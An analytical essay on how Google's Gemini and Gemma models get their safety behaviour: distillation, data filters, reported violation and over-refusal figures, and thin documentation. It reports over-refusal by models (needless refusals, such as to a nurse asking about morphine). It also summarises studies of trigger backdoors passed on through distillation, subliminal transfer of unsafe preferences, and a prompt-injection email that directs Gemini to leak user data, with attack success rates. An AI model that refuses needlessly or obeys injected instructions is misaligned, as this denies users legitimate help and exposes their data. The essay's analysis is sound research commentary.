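Many people run quantised versions of Gemma, which store their weights with less precision so that they fit on smaller machines. For Gemma 3, the team made these versions by fine-tuning each model for about 5,000 steps, with the full-precision model's probabilities as the target. This is one more round of distillation, so a quantised Gemma's refusals depend partly on how well this last step preserved those of the full-precision model.

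### Distillation on the student's own answers

Answers written by a teacher model rarely contain the student model's own mistakes. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the student begins, "Sure, first find". A cautious teacher would almost never start that way, so its answers wouldn't show the student how to recover.

For Gemma 2, the team also ran distillation "on the student's distribution", which addresses this gap. The student writes an answer, and at each point the teacher supplies probabilities for the next token. After "Sure, first find", a good teacher might favour words that steer the answer away from helping with the lock, but a worse one might favour words that continue the help, and the student would learn to do the same.

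The details of this step can change how often the student refuses. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compared a version that scores whole answers with versions that match the teacher one token at a time. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. A smaller Qwen3 student trained with the whole-answer version refused nearly all of them, while the token-level versions didn't cause this problem. The whole-answer version favours opening words that both models would already continue in similar ways, even if the teacher would seldom choose those words. This probably favours refusals because they are formulaic.

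*Gemma 2* cites two earlier papers for its method. Strauss and colleagues cite one for the whole-answer version and the other for the token-level version. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* cites the token-level paper but not the other. Citations are weak evidence of what a team did, but if the Gemma Team used the whole-answer version for Gemma 2, the models may have refused more often than their teacher.

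The choice of loss matters most when the student almost never refuses. If the student gives refusal a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the *Gemma 2* formula, a form of forward KL, pushes the refusal token's score up with a strength of 0.899. Reverse KL, a common alternative, pushes it up by only about 0.009 because it gives little weight to tokens that are unlikely under the student. Strauss and colleagues taught models to use programming interfaces released after the student model, and found that forward KL transferred the knowledge but that transfer was difficult with reverse KL. A student fresh from pre-training might have similar trouble picking up refusals under reverse KL. The Gemma Team doesn't say which loss it used in post-training.

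### Good and bad refusals

A student could inherit the teacher's unwanted refusals along with the ones Google wants. Suppose the teacher refuses to help someone forge a prescription, and also refuses to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of morphine. If it gives refusal a probability of 0.8 in both cases, the student's target is 0.8 in both. This is an inference from how distillation works, since no Gemma report names any safety-specific teacher data. The answers to harmful requests could have come from another source.

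Gemma 3's teacher may have been a Gemini 2.0 model, since both use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and matching probabilities is simplest when teacher and student share tokens. But the team could have reused the tokenizer for convenience. Google later described the Gemini 2.0 models as refusing a wide variety of harmless requests. Even if one of them was the teacher, the reinforcement learning that followed could have removed many of the needless refusals.

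### Experiments with other teachers and students

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether safety passes from teacher to student, and found fairly consistently that a safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. In the multilingual experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B became easier to attack after training on o1-mini's answers, even though only 3.1% of attacks succeeded against o1-mini itself. The success rate against the larger Gemma-3-12B also rose, by 6.8 percentage points.

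Harmless training data can have a similar effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into the 2-billion-parameter version, using ordinary instructions with no harmful requests. Before distillation, the smaller model complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards, it complied with 51.4% if the training text used Gemma's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) and 19.2% if it didn't.

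The teacher doesn't seem to have caused this. Training on the dataset's own answers, with no teacher, raised compliance to 53.2% when the researchers used the template. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's template, but their Gemma results are less clear. Compliance was 18.3% when only the student had the template and 16.9% when only the teacher had it, so the large increase appeared only when both had it.

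Both experiments started with student models that had finished safety training, and these models then lost some of their safety behavior. Google starts from a pre-trained model, which has much less safety behavior to lose. The findings are therefore a more direct warning to developers who train a downloaded Gemma model further. For Google, they suggest that the distillation prompts need to include harmful requests, because a cautious teacher model offers little protection if it never receives any.

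Other work shows that attitudes can pass from a teacher model to a student through answers unrelated to safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people in order to meet a business goal and one that tended to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen then trained three smaller models, two from outside the Qwen family, separately on each teacher's correct answers and tested them on workplace dilemmas. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. For a student from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Teachers built on a Mistral model had a weaker and less consistent effect.

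The students' willingness to answer harmful requests didn't follow their teachers' in the same way. But the two Qwen teachers had complied with such requests at almost the same rate, so the study can't show whether refusals transfer less easily than attitudes. It is still relevant to Gemma 3, which was trained with reinforcement learning after distillation. When Tang and Yen trained the students further on preference data, harm avoidance increased, but the original teacher still had an effect.

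The method of distillation can make a large difference to whether a student model learns its teacher's refusals. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger, a combination of common words such as "name" and "many". They then trained students on either the teacher's written answers or its probabilities, using ordinary prompts and no examples of the triggered refusals. The table shows how often each student refused prompts that contained the trigger.

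| Student | Before distillation | Trained on written answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The written answers showed almost no sign of the habit because the full trigger rarely appeared. The probabilities could still reveal it because the individual trigger words were common in the training text and may have slightly raised the teacher's probability of refusing.

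A deliberately planted trigger is artificial, and Mansurov and colleagues got these results with the trigger that worked best. But it resembles a real kind of over-refusal, in which words such as "inject" or "drop" make a model refuse a harmless question about databases. If Gemma's teacher tended to do this, the student might learn it from the teacher's probabilities even if every written answer in the dataset was sensible.

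Developers can also limit what the student learns from the teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations, which made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They had the student answer 100 harmful requests and trained it to match the teacher on only 50 tokens associated with refusing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests across seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. In a test of ordinary instructions, judges preferred the student's answers to an older model's 94.0% of the time, compared with 96.0% before training. A student that had learned to refuse everything couldn't have scored so well, though ordinary instructions are an easier test of over-refusal than harmless requests that sound dangerous. The Gemma Team describes no comparable restriction.

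Pathmanathan and Huang found that a larger teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. The Gemma Team found that a small teacher worked better for short training runs and a large one for long runs, but the team measured only how well the student predicted text.

Gemma 4's thinking mode adds another way for the model to become less cautious. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on reasoning data weakened their safety training. Across three generations of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models, the harmfulness rate rose from 36.8 to 42.8 and then 55.5. Despite being more harmful, the newest model also refused slightly more harmless requests than the first. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a much smaller decline in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and further safety training more than made up for it. Accuracy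 at identifying risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, in the models it examined, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the model would refuse. The same opening sentences had broadly similar effects on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because both had learned the pattern from it. If the Gemma Team also took its reasoning data from a teacher model, a few stock openings could strongly influence what Gemma 4 refuses.

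### What the filters remove

All four Gemma reports describe a filter for fine-tuning data, in almost the same words. It removes examples that show any of the following:

- certain personal information
- unsafe or toxic model outputs
- mistaken self-identification, such as an answer in which Gemma introduces itself as another company's chatbot
- duplication of other examples

Mistaken self-identification is a natural problem when one model writes another's answers, because the answers may include the teacher model's name. The other categories could also apply to human writing, although the phrase "model outputs" suggests the team mainly had generated answers in mind.

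The description of the filter's scope changes between reports. *Gemma* and *Gemma 2* describe filtering "when using synthetic data", although *Gemma 2* also mentions in passing that all of its post-training data is filtered. *Gemma 3* and *Gemma 4* describe filtering post-training data in general and don't mention synthetic data in that passage. The team may have extended the filter to human-written examples, or it may have stopped singling out synthetic data because most of its data was synthetic by then. The change could also be only in the wording. Neither of the later reports gives enough detail to tell.

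The filter targets unsafe outputs, so a harmful request can stay in the dataset if the answer is acceptable. If the teacher gives an unsafe answer, the filter removes the example, and the student isn't trained on that request unless the team generates another answer. The requests that are hardest to answer safely would be the most likely to be removed, as in the experiment with political refusals.

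A needless refusal would normally pass the filter. For example, a refusal to answer a nurse's question about morphine contains no toxic language or personal information and doesn't misidentify the model. Deduplication might catch it if the teacher model gave the same stock refusal hundreds of times and the team compared only the answers. If the team compared whole examples, the refusals would count as distinct because the questions differ. Reducing over-refusal therefore requires a separate check for helpfulness, which the description of the filter doesn't include.

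The team doesn't explain which tools it uses for filtering, where it sets the threshold, or how much data it removes. It filtered the first Gemma's pre-training data with simple rules and classifier models, and it may have used similar tools on the answers.

Filters also can't remove attitudes that no single answer displays. Tang and Yen's data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so a safety filter would have had nothing obvious to delete. Much of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those tokens out of training shrank the gap between the two Granite students by 59% and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students by 29%. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a student AI agent inherited its teacher's preference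 for an unsafe action, even though the researchers had removed telltale keywords and trained it only on safe examples.

It isn't clear how far this applies to Gemma. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that traits pass through unrelated data mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, and only with training methods like LoRA. A Gemma student is smaller than its teacher, so they can't start from the same weights. But Tang and Yen found transfer between model families, so different starting weights don't rule out the transfer of attitudes through ordinary answers.

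### Refusals that reduce hallucination

The paragraph on filtering in each report also mentions refusals that the team deliberately includes to reduce made-up answers, rather than to turn down harmful requests. The team found that Gemma did better on tests of factual accuracy when the training data included examples of "in-context attribution, hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations". These examples teach the model to credit information to the text it was given, express uncertainty, and decline to answer when it would otherwise invent something.

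If someone asks who won a village chess tournament in 1931, the model almost certainly doesn't know and should say so. The right answer to such a question depends on the model's knowledge, so a larger model might properly answer one that a smaller model should decline. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model may know a good deal but should still decline. That response depends on Google's safety policy and should be the same for every model.

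That difference makes copying a teacher's refusals risky. A large teacher may answer an obscure question correctly, but a small student that imitates its confident answer without knowing the fact learns to guess. Distillation could teach the student suitable caution about nerve agents but too little about chess results. The refusals the team includes may partly correct for this.

Training examples of "I don't know" could also have a side effect on safety behaviour. If their wording is similar to that of refusals such as "I can't help with that", a student model might confuse the two and tell a nurse who asks about morphine that it has no information. The team writes that including these examples didn't worsen performance on other metrics, but it doesn't name the metrics, so they may not have included over-refusal.

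## What the reported safety results show about the data

Google has published safety scores for many Gemini and Gemma models. If the synthetic data works, models trained on it should break the safety policies less often without refusing more harmless requests. The scores show some progress of this kind and several setbacks, but the models being compared differ in much more than their safety data.

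### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 against Gemini 1.5

*Gemini 2.5* reports automated test results for four models. The Gemini Team compared the three Flash models with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro. A minus sign is better in the first three rows, where it means fewer violations, and a plus sign is better in the last row.

| Measure | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
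| Violations, English text | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Violations, text in other languages | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Violations, questions about images | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

All four models did better than their 1.5 counterparts on English text and worse on images. The 2.0 models were less helpful, and the 2.5 models were more helpful.

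The Flash models share a baseline, so they can also be compared with each other. 2.5 Flash lost about a third of 2.0 Flash's safety improvement on English text and all of its improvement in other languages. The helpfulness score rose by 26.8 between the two models. It looks as though the team accepted a few more violations to make an overcautious model more willing to answer.

The size of that tradeoff is hard to judge because the team doesn't give the underlying violation rates or say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If they are percentage points, Gemini 1.5 Flash must have broken policy on at least 14.3% of the English prompts. If they are relative changes, a model that failed on 2% of prompts, for example, would now fail on about 1.7%. Percentage points are more likely, since Google's later documents use absolute differences. The team had recently updated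 the text tests and warns that the results aren't comparable with those in earlier reports.

### Over-refusal and the manual review

The Gemini Team attributes the 2.0 models' low helpfulness to over-refusal, which it set out to reduce in Gemini 2.5. But the helpfulness score also covers how well a model follows instructions. In automated red teaming, 2.0 Flash had slightly fewer helpfulness failures than 1.5 Flash, so Google's two measures conflict on whether that model became more or less helpful.

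The team adds that greater willingness to answer can affect the automated safety scores. If a novelist asks for a speech by a bigoted politician in the 1930s, a model that writes it might break the hate speech policy, which a refusal can't do. An automated judge might also flag the speech without accounting for the story around it.

Staff therefore reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction, and staff saw no increase in violations elsewhere.

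This is a sensible check and a plausible account of the text results, but it fits the image results less well. Image violations also rose for the two 2.0 models, which were the ones that refused too much, so a new willingness to answer can't easily explain that rise. Safety data for images may have been weaker. The team found in 2023 that training on text alone did little for requests with pictures.

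The review also has limits as evidence. The team doesn't say how many answers its staff read or what counts as egregious, and a review of flagged answers can't find violations that the judge missed. If false positives are common, part of the 2.0 models' apparent gain in safety could be a drop in false positives, because a model that refuses more often gives the judge fewer answers to wrongly flag.

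### Later Gemini models

Google now reports such comparisons in model cards, the short documents it publishes with each model. The card for Gemini 3 Pro compares it with 2.5 Pro, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) compares that model with 3.7 Flash. The figures are absolute differences in automated test scores.

| Measure | 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash |
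|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −10.4 | −0.4 |
| Violations, multiple languages | +0.2 | +5.4 |
| Violations, questions about images | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Tone | +7.9 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on text by a large margin, which implies that 2.5 Pro had broken policy on at least 10.4% of the prompts in that test. Those prompts must therefore be much harder than the ones in ordinary use. Violations on images rose again, though the card describes the rise as non-egregious.

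The refusal results suggest that 3 Pro and 3.8 Flash both refused somewhat more borderline requests than their predecessors, although Google DeepMind describes unjustified refusals as low in each case. The 3.8 Flash card specifies that a lower score is better, and the 3 Pro card labels its figure "non-egregious", as it does its other regressions. However, both cards describe the test as measuring a model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe, which makes a higher score sound better.

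Smaller updates changed text safety results little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a 0.10 rise in text violations over 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports a rise of 1.17 points over 3.6 Flash. Without sample sizes, nobody outside Google can tell changes this small from noise. Adding up the changes across models wouldn't help, because Google keeps revising the tests.

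The step from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash is the most informative about data because fewer things changed than between generations. Google DeepMind built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the 3.7 card for the architecture and training dataset. Violations across languages rose by 5.4 points, while text violations barely changed. Something in the additional training apparently made the model less cautious in languages other than English. Google DeepMind doesn't identify the cause in the 3.8 card, and it also reports that its human red teamers found similar or better content safety overall.

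### Human comparisons for Gemma

For the first two generations of Gemma, the Gemma Team asked people to compare the models' answers to prompts about safety with those of a competing model. *Gemma* describes about 400 held-out prompts and a comparison with Mistral 7B v0.2, an open model of similar size. *Gemma 2* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for the comparison. The percentages below are for Gemma.

| Model | Rival | Win | Tie | Loss | Score |
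|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 48.5% | 23.2% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 51.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GPT-4o | 37.4% | 10.8% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o | 53% | 9% | 38% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | 48.2% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | 49.6% | 10.8% | 39.6% | 55% |

The score counts each tie as half a win. For Gemma 1.1 7B against Mistral, that is 51.5 + 23.9/2, or about 63.5. This pulls every score towards 50%, especially for models with many ties. Without ties, Gemma 2 9B wins 63% of comparisons and the 2B model wins 58%, although their published scores are almost the same. The 9B row adds up to only 95.7%. The published score matches the printed wins and ties, so the loss figure is probably a misprint.

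Gemma 1.1 7B appears in both sets, scoring 63.5% against Mistral and 42.8% against GPT-4o, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. Gemma 2 9B's 57.8% against GPT-4o is lower than the older model's 63.5% against Mistral, but this doesn't show that safety declined, because the main difference is a stronger opponent. The prompts and raters may have changed as well. Against GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B scored 15 points more than Gemma 1.1 7B, which is good evidence that people preferred the newer model's answers to these prompts.

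The precision of the scores is less clear. If each of the 400 prompts had been judged once, the margin of error for Gemma 1.1 7B against Mistral would be about 4 points either way. The reported interval is 60.7% to 66.1%, or about 2.7 points either way, which corresponds to roughly 900 independent judgements. Several people therefore probably rated the same prompts. Repeated ratings make the score for those prompts more reliable but don't add new kinds of harmful request. *Gemma 2* gives no interval for its safety scores.

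Two patterns suggest that post-training improved safety. Gemma 1.1 2B beat Mistral on safety but lost to it on instruction following, with a score of 45%, so its safety wins weren't just a by-product of generally better answers. For Gemma 2, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose with size, from 26.5% to 34.1% to 37.7%, but the safety score hardly changed, so whatever made the answers safer worked about as well in the smallest model as in the largest. All three sizes had broadly the same post-training recipe, including the teacher's answers, the human ratings and the filters, so this pattern doesn't show which part was responsible.

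The progress looks smaller on public benchmarks. *Gemma 2* reports average toxicity scores on RealToxicity and ToxiGen, where lower is better. From Gemma 1.1 7B to Gemma 2 9B, the RealToxicity score rose from 8.04 to 8.25 and the ToxiGen score from 38.75 to 39.30. In the smallest models, the ToxiGen score rose from 29.64 to 48.32. These benchmarks measure offensive language and wouldn't detect a better answer to a request for weapon instructions, so the results don't contradict the human comparisons, but they do suggest that the improvement was specific to some kinds of harm.

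It is also unclear what the raters rewarded. If their instructions favoured caution, a model could win by refusing more often. Neither report includes a measure of needless refusals alongside the safety score.

### Violations without figures

People also labelled whether Gemma's answers to synthetic adversarial queries violated policy, which could give a direct violation rate. The Gemma Team describes the result for Gemma 2 as "significantly lower", especially on child safety, without naming the baseline or giving a number. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls its rate "significantly low overall", also without a number. The team says it chose a streamlined set of evaluations for Gemma 3 because thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about less capable ones.

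The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* makes the strongest claims. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and "minimal policy violations" at every size, for both text and images. Google ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right condition for a model that people will download. The report also mentions low levels of unjustified refusal. But it gives no rates, sample sizes or examples, so a reader can't tell whether "minimal" means one violation in a hundred prompts or one in ten thousand.

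### What else changed

The main problem is that none of these reports compares a model trained with synthetic safety data to an otherwise identical model trained without it. Google changed nearly everything at once between generations, so even precise figures would not isolate the effect of the synthetic data.

For Gemma 2, the team extended the post-training data, took most of the training answers from a larger teacher model, replaced the reward model, and averaged several trained models into the final one. Any of these changes could have made Gemma 2's answers safer.

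Gemini 2.5 differs from 1.5 in its architecture, pre-training data, methods for filtering that data, and amount of reinforcement learning. It also reasons before it answers. The Gemini Team filters pre-training data for its strictest policies, so the model may have less knowledge of some harmful subjects before post-training. Models of Flash size and below are distilled from a larger teacher model, which may account for some of 2.5 Flash's caution or lapses.

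The Gemma Team has published controlled comparisons on other matters. To choose a design for the attention layers, it compared two versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that differed only in that design, and their average scores were 50.3 and 50.8. It has published similar tests of network depth and image resolution. It also compared fine-tuning mixtures for the first Gemma partly on safety, so it has probably seen the effect of changing some of the safety data, but it published its choice without the results.

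### A result that Google credits to training

The Gemini Team attributes one security result to a particular kind of training. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read for a user. The team tested an attacker's email that told Gemini to send the user's private information to the attacker. Gemini wrote the synthetic conversations containing this information, and three automated methods searched for wording that would make the attack work. The table gives the best success rate each method achieved over 500 held-out scenarios.

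| Attack method | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic: a model rewrites the instructions using the target's estimated chance of complying | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam search: the attack adds random tokens that raise that chance | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP: a model tries scenarios such as role-play and sees only the target's answers | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |

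The team says the 2.5 models resist these attacks better because of adversarial training it added in that generation. This training is a natural explanation for the large drop from 67.2% to 4.2% under beam search. But beam search still succeeded against 2.5 Pro 63.8% of the time after the same generation of training, so the training's effect depends heavily on the model.

2.0 Flash-Lite did better than 2.0 Flash against two of the attacks, but the team thinks this was probably because it was less capable, not because it had better defences. Similarly, a test of harmful requests could count a weak model as safe when it merely fails to give usable instructions for making a weapon.

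### The missing experiment

Experiments by Samvelyan and colleagues with Llama and by Kutasov and colleagues with Claude leave little doubt that synthetic safety data can have large effects. Some of these effects are harmful, such as the jump in over-refusal reported in *Safety for Whom?*. These studies make it likely that Google's data affects its models too, but they can't show how much, or in which direction the details of the data change the models' behavior.

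To find out, Google could start several copies of one pre-trained model and give them the same ordinary training data, reward model and filters. Only the safety examples would differ:

| Version | Harmful requests written by | Safe answers written by |
|---|---|---|
| A | no safety examples | no safety examples |
| B | people | people |
| C | people | a model |
| D | a model | people |
| E | a model | a model |

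Comparing B with C would show the effect of having a model write the answers, and comparing B with D would show the effect of having a model write the requests. Version E might do worse than either C or D would suggest, for example if a model writes requests that are easy for another model to answer. Version A would show how much caution comes from the rest of the training. Versions B to E would need the same number of examples, since otherwise one could look better only because it had more data. A model can write far more examples than people can, so a further version with a much larger synthetic set would be worth adding.

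The team would have to test each version after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, because the later stage might erase the differences between versions. It would also have to count needless refusals along with violations, because otherwise a version that refused every request would score best.

Small differences need large tests. Suppose two versions break policy on 10% and 8% of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

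(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 prompts

That is eight times the size of the first Gemma's safety set, though giving every version the same prompts could reduce the number. Repeating the training with different random seeds would be more expensive, but using a small Gemma would keep the cost down. Outsiders could run a version of this experiment because the Gemma Team releases its pre-trained models as well as the finished ones. But they would have to write their own safety data, so they would be testing the method rather than Google's dataset.

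### When models write both the training and the test

People should write some of the test prompts in such an experiment, because a model would probably miss the same requests as the model that wrote the training prompts.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose generated prompts resemble 80% of the harmful requests people send, and a model breaks policy on 2% of those requests but on 30% of the rest, which use slang or refer to local events that the generator can't reproduce. A test using generated prompts would report a violation rate of 2%, but the true rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If more synthetic training cut the reported rate to 1%, the true rate would fall only to 6.8%.

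Google addresses this concern with assurance evaluations, whose prompts the developers never see. This keeps the test prompts out of training, but they can still come from the same kind of source as the development prompts. For Gemini 1.0, both came from the same model-expanded set. The Gemini Team says it has since kept updating its adversarial datasets as risks change, but it doesn't say who or what writes the new prompts.

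The assurance results for Gemini 2.5 are still useful as a check on the development tests. The assurance group found lower violation rates than for the 1.5 and 2.0 models in most types of input, and child safety results that met or improved on the launch thresholds. Images were the weak point in both sets of tests, although the group described the overall violation rate as low. Because both sets showed this weakness, it is unlikely to be the result of one faulty judge. The group also found slightly more violations when the model's reasoning was visible, which suggests that training had made the final answers more careful than the reasoning behind them. The group gives no figures for these results because the changing datasets make strict comparison difficult.

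One assurance finding may reflect the training data. Testers showed the models pictures of people and asked questions that couldn't be answered from the pictures, so the models should have declined to guess. The 2.0 and 2.5 models guessed less often than the 1.5 models, but they guessed more often about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. The team doesn't give a cause, but safety examples that mostly paired refusals with pictures of darker-skinned people could produce such a gap.

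Researchers outside Google can test its models with prompts that Google's generators did not produce, but the violation rates they report still vary widely. Before altering the smallest Gemma 2 model, Zhang and colleagues measured a violation rate of 5.0% in their multilingual study, and Budathoki and colleagues measured 16.0%. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the prompts and the methods of judging. A violation rate for Gemma 4 would mean little without a description of both.

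## How much detail each generation of documents gives

Google's documents vary widely in how much they disclose about safety data. The Gemini 1.0 report explains in a few paragraphs where its harmful requests came from and how a model revised the answers. For a Gemini model released in 2026, the only information given about training data may be a reference to an earlier model's card.

### The documents side by side

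The table compares what the documents disclose about training data for harmful requests. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient, here the synthetic safety data, to measure its effect. The Gemini 1.0 row describes the revised report, not the original of December 2023. The table omits the Gemini 1.5 report (2024), which was not examined. Its Gemini rows end with the Gemini 3 series.

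| Document | Synthetic safety data | Generator | Quantities | Human review | Who rated answers | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 report | Requests and answers | Not named | About 20 harm types | Test prompts and some answers | People, in the general account | No |
| Gemini 2.5 report | Requests and answers | Gemini for red teaming, otherwise not named | Red-teaming output per hour | Some answers and guidelines | People and a Critic | No |
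| Gemini 3 series cards | Synthetic data in general | Not named | None | Flagged test answers | "Human and critic feedback" | No |
| Gemma 1 report | Synthetic data in general | Not named | None | None described | People; a model compared data mixtures | Mixtures compared, results unpublished |
| Gemma 2 report | Synthetic data in general, and test queries | An unnamed teacher | Answers "predominantly" synthetic | Labels on test answers | Not stated | No |
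| Gemma 3 report | Test queries only | An unnamed teacher | None | Labels on test answers | People | No |
| Gemma 4 report | None described | Not named | None | None described | Not stated | No |

Only the first Gemma report mentions an ablation, and it does not include the results. Few of the documents identify the model that generated the safety data, and none gives the number of safety examples.

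Counting the filled cells in the table would be misleading, because a filled cell can be based on a single clause. The Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports look about equally informative in the table, but the 1.0 report gives more detail on how the team chose subjects for its requests, while the 2.5 report gives more on how models grade answers and search for failures. To reconstruct the whole process, a reader would need both reports and would have to assume that the team still did in 2025 what it had described in 2023.

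The Gemma reports become less informative about training data over time, though unevenly. The first gives the most detail on how a model's judgement shaped the training mixture, and the second on how many of the answers a model wrote. The fourth mostly describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, so it doesn't fill in what the Gemma 3 report left out.

### From technical reports to model cards

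Google publishes model cards as well as technical reports. The cards are shorter and cover what Google considers essential, such as a model's limitations and safety performance. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which describes a setting that makes Gemini 2.5 put more effort into hard problems, compares technical reports to academic papers and refers readers who want more detail to the Gemini 2.5 report.

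Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, before either document was ready. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it still had no model card. They described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

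The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Fortune reported that critics found the card meagre. It also quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that a fuller safety report would follow "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that Google might stop releasing separate test results for fine-tuned versions of its models.

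Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 28 entries for Gemini, 16 of them dated 2026. Deep Think and a version of Gemini 2.5 for operating computers each have their own card, and the cards for ordinary updates usually include new safety scores. Google now documents far more models than it did in 2023, but it gives less information about their training data.

The commitments Google made may help explain this. As Nolan and Kahn describe them, the White House commitments called for reports on safety tests, performance limits, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The Seoul commitments covered capabilities, suitable uses and risk assessments. None of these items requires a company to explain how it made its training data, so Google could meet them all without mentioning that a model wrote the refusals.

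In the 9 May version of the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described the post-training data in one sentence as vetted instruction-tuning data, a multimodal collection of paired instructions and responses, and human preference and tool-use data. "Paired instructions and responses" could cover refusals written by a contractor or refusals drafted and revised by a model. The card doesn't mention synthetic data. Google didn't give an account of the safety recipe until the technical report in July, more than three months after the launch. That report describes models both finding adversarial prompts and helping to revise answers.

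Google was more open in the card about the results of training. It listed over-refusal and tone as the model's main safety limitations and acknowledged that the model's refusals could still sound "preachy". Developers could plan for those faults but couldn't tell whether they came from the example answers, the human ratings or the Critic.

Safety scores can't make up for the missing description either, because they change with the tests. The May card reported that a preview of 2.5 Pro broke policy less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 8.6 percentage points on text prompts and 2.8 points on image prompts. In the technical report's comparison, 2.5 Pro broke policy 0.9 points less often on text and 1.8 points more often on images. Google had kept revising its tests, and the two documents may also describe different versions of the model. Someone who read only the card would think the safety training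 did much more than the report suggests.

### The chain of Gemini 3 cards

In the Gemini 3 Pro card, published in November 2025, Google DeepMind told readers to expect more information than in earlier cards, including about the training dataset. The card does give somewhat more, listing publicly available datasets, crawled and licensed data, user data, material that Google acquires or produces in its business, and "AI-generated synthetic data". It gives more detail about synthetic data than the 2.5 Pro card.

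The phrase applies to the entire training dataset, so it could refer to math problems, code, conversations or refusals, in any proportion. The card also lists human and critic feedback among its safety measures, but doesn't describe the critic's rubric or the human raters. The top of the 2.5 Pro card included a promise of a technical report for each model family, which this card omits.

Later cards give even less detail. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the 3 Pro card for the training dataset, its processing, the safety policies and the known limitations. The safety information in the 3.1 Pro card itself is mainly test results.

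For some models, readers must follow several references to find any description of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings, refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) for these details. That card refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The sentence in the 3 Flash card names the wrong model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, presumably because someone copied it from another card. The description in the 3 Pro card, the fourth document, is three words long: "AI-generated synthetic data".

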